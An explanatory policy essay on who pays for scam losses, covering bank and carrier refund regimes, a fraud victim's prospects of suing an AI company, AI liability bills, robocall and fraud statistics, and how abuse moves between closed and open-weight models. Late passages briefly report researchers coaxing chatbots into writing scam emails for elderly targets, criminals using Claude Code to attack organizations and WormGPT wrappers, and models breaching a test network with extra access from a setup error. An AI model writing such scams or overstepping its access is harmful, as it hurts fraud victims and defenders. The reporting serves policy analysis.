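Still, the British rule gives phone carriers no financial reason to block scam calls. British carriers have added filters because of Ofcom's rules and complaints from their own customers. Singapore's carriers had also begun filtering texts before the framework took effect, so liability doesn't explain why they started. Predictions of how refunds would change carriers' behavior are still mostly guesses based on how banks have behaved.

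As a first step, the PSR plans to consult on collecting yearly data about the platforms and services that fraudsters use. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules the consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. Collecting this data might embarrass some companies, but it wouldn't require them to compensate victims.

Australia's approach covers carriers and platforms, but a victim's compensation depends on a breach being found. Consumer Action's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), from a group of consumer organizations, warns that victims will have "no chance at compensation or recovery" if the framework is weak. A victim can't inspect her carrier's filters. Each company would have to give her a statement about whether it complied, but it would write that statement itself. The complaints authority should help, because it could demand documents and add other companies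 to a case.

Equal shares are unfair in a different way, since a carrier that missed one duty could owe as much as a bank that ignored several warnings. The Treasury accepts this because arguments about exact shares would delay the victim's money. That is reasonable for a loss of A$10,000, but less so for a loss of A$1 million.

### Could a fraud victim sue an AI company today?

None of these four systems requires a model provider to refund someone who lost money to a scam letter its model wrote. The victim would have to rely on ordinary law, which in the United States usually means suing for negligence. She would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

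She may fail on the last requirement, because American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

The victim would also have to show that the fraud was foreseeable. AI companies' own rules forbid scams, so they clearly foresee fraud in general, but courts usually require more than that before they hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. One polite request about a frozen bank account gives a provider little reason to expect a theft. The victim could sue much more easily if the provider had kept serving a reseller after several banks complained about that reseller.

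The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had helped the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The Court rejected the claim and compared the companies to phone and internet providers, which don't normally become accomplices just by serving the public. The case was about a federal terrorism law, but an AI company would cite it.

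Causation is probably the hardest part. Even if a victim can trace the letter that fooled her to a model, the fraudster might have fooled her with a letter he wrote himself. Suppose that a letter written by the fraudster fools 10 people in 10,000 and an AI-written one fools 15. The AI accounts for five of the 15 victims, but nobody can tell which five, so each victim has only a one-in-three chance of being one of them. All 15 would lose in civil court, which normally requires a victim to show that the AI more likely than not made the difference.

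If the AI letter fooled 25 people, the chance that it caused any one victim's loss would be 60%, and all 25 could win, including the ten who would have fallen for the plain letter. A court could avoid both results by making the provider pay a share of each loss equal to that chance, but courts do this only in unusual cases. The provider could also argue that the man would have got the same letter from an open-weight model.

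Recent lawsuits have mostly involved other kinds of harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. That December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. Adams's case is closer to a fraud victim's because she wasn't the one using the chatbot. But both cases involve a death and long conversations, which give a court much more to examine than one letter does.

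Since January 2026, a California law has barred AI companies from using the defense that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so the law would hardly help the pensioner.

European law won't help her much either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of carelessness. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume causation in some cases where a company had broken its duties.

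### Proposals for AI liability

Most proposals resemble something that governments have already tried or considered for banks or phone companies.

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest banking or telephone design |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate, 2025 | Let people sue developers over careless design, missing warnings or dangerous defects | Australia's "reasonable steps", with some strict liability added |
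| Rhode Island bill S 358, 2025 | Make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model | Britain's refunds, which don't depend on a bank's carelessness |
| California bill SB 813, 2025 | Give developers certified by an approved private body a defense in court | The FCC's idea of protecting carriers that use an accredited firm to check customers |
| Illinois bill SB 3444, 2026 | Shield developers from liability for some catastrophes if they weren't reckless and had published safety reports | Protection for carriers that file a plan against robocalls, if the FCC had offered it |
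| White House recommendations to Congress, March 2026 | Stop states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes | British phone companies, which owe nothing under the refund rule |
| Compulsory insurance, proposed by several legal scholars | Make sure that a developer can pay if it loses a case | Capital requirements for banks |

The Rhode Island bill goes furthest, but it targets harm that the user neither intended nor could have expected. A scammer intends the harm, so his victim would probably get nothing under it. The limit makes sense if the goal is to make developers responsible for unpredictable models, but it leaves deliberate misuse, the problem that banks and carriers face, to other laws.

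British-style refunds would be hard to apply to scam letters written by AI, because a letter doesn't show which model wrote it, whereas every transfer identifies the two banks that have to pay. A refund could also far exceed what the provider earned. In the earlier example, fifty scam letters brought in 15 cents, so refunding one $10,000 loss would take the revenue from more than 66,000 such orders. Banks also earn little from a single transfer, but they know roughly what fraud costs them, which in Britain is about 12 pence per £1,000 transferred. AI companies have no such figure, and a provider that feared unlimited refunds might refuse to write about frozen accounts at all, even for a bank.

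The negligence approach of the AI LEAD Act would let companies serve more honest requests, but courts would have to decide what reasonable care means one case at a time. Australia's codes define it in advance. A similar code for AI companies might require them to investigate credible reports from banks, cut off resellers that can't identify their customers, and keep records for a fixed period. A victim would then need to show that a company broke a known rule, although she would still have to overcome the problem of causation.

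Safe harbors have the opposite weakness. A developer that can get protection by publishing a report will publish one, whatever it does about scammers afterward. SB 813 tried to fix this by having an outside body certify developers and withdraw the certificate if they fell short. That could work if the certifier checked real accounts and complaints. But developers would choose and presumably pay the certifier, so it might be as reluctant to lose a customer as an originating provider is.

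Insurance would help cover judgments that small AI companies couldn't pay. An insurer has a reason to check its customer's defenses, because it pays when they fail. But it has to be able to estimate the risk first. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, which suggests they didn't think they could estimate it. A cap on each claim, like Britain's £85,000 limit, would make the largest claims easier to insure, though one widely used model could still lead to thousands of claims at once.

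## Did fraud fall, or did it move elsewhere?

Americans complain about unwanted calls roughly half as often as in 2021, but they get nearly as many robocalls. Their reported losses to fraud of all kinds have grown about fivefold since 2020. Some fraud has probably moved from recorded calls to live callers, texts and social media. Nobody knows how much of it moved because of enforcement, since no study has followed the same criminals across all these routes.

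### What each figure counts

The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both count complaints. The FTC also adds up the losses people report, and YouMail estimates how many robocalls Americans get.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing complaints to the FCC | 53,763 in 2020 | 29,180 in 2024 | Spoofing that nobody noticed |
| Do Not Call complaints to the FCC | 92,043 in 2020 | 73,028 in 2024 | Calls that people ignored |
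| Unwanted-call complaints to the FTC | 5.0 million in fiscal 2021 | 2.6 million in fiscal 2025 | Calls that people ignored |
| YouMail's estimate of robocalls | 50 to 55 billion a year | 48.7 billion in the year to June 2026 | Calls dialed by hand |
| Fraud losses reported to the FTC | $12.5 billion in 2024 | $15.9 billion in 2025 | Losses that victims never report |

Spoofing complaints to the FCC fell 46% in four years. Do Not Call complaints, which concern sales calls to people who have asked not to get them, fell to 57,917 in 2023 but rose 26% the next year. The FCC may count one complaint up to three times, for example if it concerns a recorded sales call from a spoofed number.

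The FTC's *DNC Data Book 2025* shows a similar rebound. Complaints fell to 2.1 million in fiscal 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, still about 48% below 2021. Complaints about recorded calls rose 46% that year, while those about live callers rose 5%.

Complaints can also fall because people stop answering the phone. The FCC and AARP, which represents older Americans, advise people never to answer unknown numbers, according to a letter to AT&T from Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). People who follow that advice have less to complain about, even if just as many scammers call. Still, complaints seem to rise and fall with the number of scam calls to some extent. TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* notes that FTC complaints and YouMail's count of scam robocalls both jumped in July 2025.

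Whether robocalls appear to be rising or falling depends on the months chosen. Murray, Tracy and Mela of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (2025) that scam and telemarketing robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.14 billion a month in 2024. That was slightly above the 2019 average, before Congress passed the TRACED Act. But total robocalls were already falling and reached a low of just under 3.8 billion in October, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025).

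By July 2026 the monthly robocall total was back up to 4.35 billion, the highest in a year. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that 2.13 billion of these were telemarketing or suspected scams, almost exactly the monthly average for 2024. Over five years, robocall volume has risen and fallen a good deal but changed little overall.

### Why losses rise when calls don't

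The money criminals take depends on three things:

*losses* = *calls* × *victims per call* × *loss per victim*

David Frankel's hypothetical robocaller placed 200,000 calls a day and took $100 from each of 50 people, for a total of $5,000. Ten people dialing chosen victims by hand might make 2,000 calls a day between them. If one pensioner gave them $20,000, they would take four times as much money with a hundredth of the calls.

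The average loss has grown. Murray and colleagues put it at $3,690 per scam-call victim for the first half of 2025, and WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) gives $3,973 for the same months of 2026. The median loss in 2025 was only $1,835, so a minority of very large losses pulls up the average. The FTC told Congress that many more people were reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. A $100,000 loss is about 54 times the median.

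Most of the reported losses also have little to do with phone calls. About half of the 2025 total came from investment scams, and social media accounted for larger losses than any other contact method, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Americans reported losing $948 million to scam calls in 2024, less than 8% of all reported fraud losses. Total losses rose by $3.4 billion the following year, so they would have gone up even if carriers had blocked every scam call.

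Losses to phone fraud rose too, by 16% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Total fraud losses rose 27% from 2024 to 2025 as a whole. The periods don't match, but phone fraud seems to account for a shrinking share of losses.

Part of the increase in reported losses could come from victims reporting fraud more often. Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) puts the number of fraud reports the FTC received in 2025 at about 3 million, up from 2.6 million. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), law enforcement agencies think only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If victims went from reporting 4% of losses to reporting 5%, reported losses would rise by 25%, nearly as much as they did in 2025, without any additional fraud.

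Attempts to correct for underreporting produce very different totals. The FTC estimated that Americans lost $196 billion in 2024. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, but it starts from the FBI's internet crime reports, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't show that losses fell. The federation's own estimates rose by about 26%.

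### Where the fraud went

The Industry Traceback Group traced 521 scam calls from live callers in 2022 and 1,408 in 2024. The number rose partly because the group chose to trace more of these calls. Police and other agencies also referred more than 800 of its US traces in 2024.

Complaints to the FTC are a better guide, although they include lawful sales calls. Among complaints that included the type of call, the share about live callers rose from 24% in fiscal 2021 to 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% as recorded calls came back. The number of complaints about live callers fell by 27% over the four years, so their share grew mainly because complaints about recorded calls fell faster.

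Americans received an average of 19.2 billion spam texts a month in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2020, according to figures the Joint Economic Committee cites from RoboKiller, a call-blocking company. In 2025, texts were the most common way scammers contacted people. Reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose 40% that year, which the FTC attributes partly to messages about unpaid road tolls.

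Scammers faced fewer controls on texts than on calls. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Robocall Mitigation Database and caller ID signatures cover only calls, and that the FCC's rules on blocking texts don't cover services such as iMessage and WhatsApp. But people were already moving to those services, so scammers would probably have followed them even without a crackdown on robocalls.

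Victims of text scams typically lose less than victims of phone call scams, with a median loss of $1,000. Fraud that moves from calls to texts may therefore do less harm per victim, though a scammer can reach many more people by text.

Complaints to the National Consumers League are consistent with this. In 2025, internet platforms overtook phone calls as the main way scammers reached people, with 48% of complaints compared with 26% for calls, according to *New Report*, the group's announcement. The group's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) cautions that its 1,376 complaints are not a representative sample.

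State attorneys general believe spoofing has become harder and scammers now look for real numbers to use, according to *Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2026). The FCC's figures fit this account, since spoofing complaints fell much faster than robocall and junk fax complaints, which fell 14%. The A-level attestations from the worst carriers in TransNexus' data fit it too, although carriers can give an A falsely. Spoofing hasn't disappeared, and the call-screening company TNS (2026) found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls had an A.

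A SIM box makes a scammer's calls look like calls from many ordinary mobile customers, each with a real number. The traceback group has found suspected SIM boxes behind scams about package deliveries, bank accounts and unauthorized orders, and behind calls aimed at Mandarin speakers. SIM box operations can be very large. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at sites around New York.

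**Domestic carriers instead of foreign ones.** The share of tracebacks that end abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under a tenth in 2025. These figures rely on what carriers report about themselves, as TransNexus notes, so they can't show where the caller was. A caller in another country may rent service from an American carrier, use a foreign carrier that registered as American, or send calls through a SIM box in New Jersey. All three can look domestic, though the first and third do involve an American company or device that the police could reach. Investigators would need the customer's internet addresses and payment records to tell these cases apart.

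### Failure, or higher costs?

Robocalls remain near their level of five years ago and losses keep rising, which could be taken as evidence that the measures failed. Murray and colleagues add that only 44% of registered phone companies said in 2025 that they had fully installed caller ID authentication, down from 47% a year earlier. They expected the country "to be in better shape than this."

The other view is that enforcement made fraud more expensive and left criminals fewer ways to commit it. Spoofing a number is free, while renting a number or SIM card costs money and leaves a record. Calls have also become so cheap that robocalls might have multiplied without the measures.

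But higher costs don't necessarily stop anyone. Frankel's robocaller placed about 4 million calls a month and kept roughly $70,000. If he had to rent numbers at $1 each and replace each one after 500 calls, he would need 8,000 numbers a month. That would double his phone costs but still leave him about $62,000. He would have little reason to quit unless enforcement reduced the number of people who answer or pay, or put him at risk of prison.

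To find out which view is right, researchers would have to estimate how much fraud there would have been on every route without the measures. Suppose the measures cut phone losses by $200 million and raised text losses by $120 million. Then 60% of the fraud no longer done by phone would have moved to texts, and victims would still be $80 million better off.

The FCC's deadlines offered a chance to test whether fraud fell or moved. Large carriers had to sign calls from mid-2021, while small carriers with their own networks had until mid-2023. Researchers could compare scam calls from the two groups during those two years. If calls from large carriers fell while calls from small ones rose by the same amount, the fraud had only moved to other carriers. Researchers would also have to ask a representative sample of people each year how scammers reached them, to detect moves to texts and social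 media. The FCC could run a cleaner test by removing defective register entries in random order and checking whether the same recordings turned up elsewhere.

No published study seems to have done all this. The closest is probably *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024), in which Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves compared data from decoy phone lines, complaints and enforcement records, some covering more than five years. They found that unsolicited calls were slowly declining and that robocallers had adapted to caller ID authentication. Those findings partly support both views, but the study didn't measure fraud outside the phone network.

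Research on other crimes suggests that displacement is usually incomplete. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention, mostly of measures such as better lighting and cameras. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and crime fell in neighboring places about as often. Phone fraud may move more easily than burglary, since a scammer can change carriers without traveling.

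There is some reason for optimism in Australia, where complaints about scam calls fell and total reported scam losses also fell by about a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024. But banks and online platforms changed their practices in the same years, so the decline can't be attributed to carriers alone.

### Where AI abuse can go

A fraudster who loses his account with one AI company can open another with a less careful company. In September 2025 Reuters reporters and the phishing researcher Fred Heiding got several well-known chatbots to write scam emails aimed at older people, sometimes with only a little persuasion. They sent some of the emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

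The fraudster can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has no account to close. At the end of 2026 the best of these models are some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

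For scam letters, this gap gives defenders no useful time. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in personalized emails written by AI, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The models they used are now more than two years old, and anyone can download something better. Downloadable software can also clone a voice from only a short recording. The gap is similarly unhelpful against influence campaigns, because their operators need convincing accounts and an audience more than better prose.

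Criminals nevertheless keep using closed models. The Record reported that OpenAI was still banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns in October 2026. The hackers who attacked about thirty organizations through Claude Code in 2025 could have used a free model, and presumably chose Claude because it worked better. Others use whatever is convenient. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model.

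These cases are weak evidence of how common each choice is. OpenAI and Anthropic can report on their own customers, but not on people who run models on their own computers, and no other company can either. This makes closed models look more popular with criminals than they are, much as tracebacks make the fraud look more American than it is.

A gap of some months between closed and open-weight models helps most with hacking. In April 2026 a model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network without help for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run, although nobody was defending it and a setup error had given them extra access. If open-weight models need another six months to catch up, software companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before most attackers have similar tools.

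This works only if defenders get access first and install the repairs. A cloud company may install them within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years, so six months makes little difference there. Attackers can also study a repair to learn what was broken, so publishing it puts anyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk.

Companies that copy a closed model can't switch to an open-weight one, because they want that particular model's answers. They can only look for another way to access it, such as a reseller or a cloud marketplace. Stopping them also protects defenders' head start over hackers, because successful copying helps rivals catch up, and some of those rivals release their models for anyone to download.

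Someone who wants to run the most capable open-weight model usually still needs another company's machines. The largest have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, these take up 500 gigabytes, which requires seven 80-gigabyte chips. Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour. A serious hacker can easily afford that, but has to open or steal an account with a compute provider. A scammer can manage with a much smaller model that runs on a gaming computer at home.
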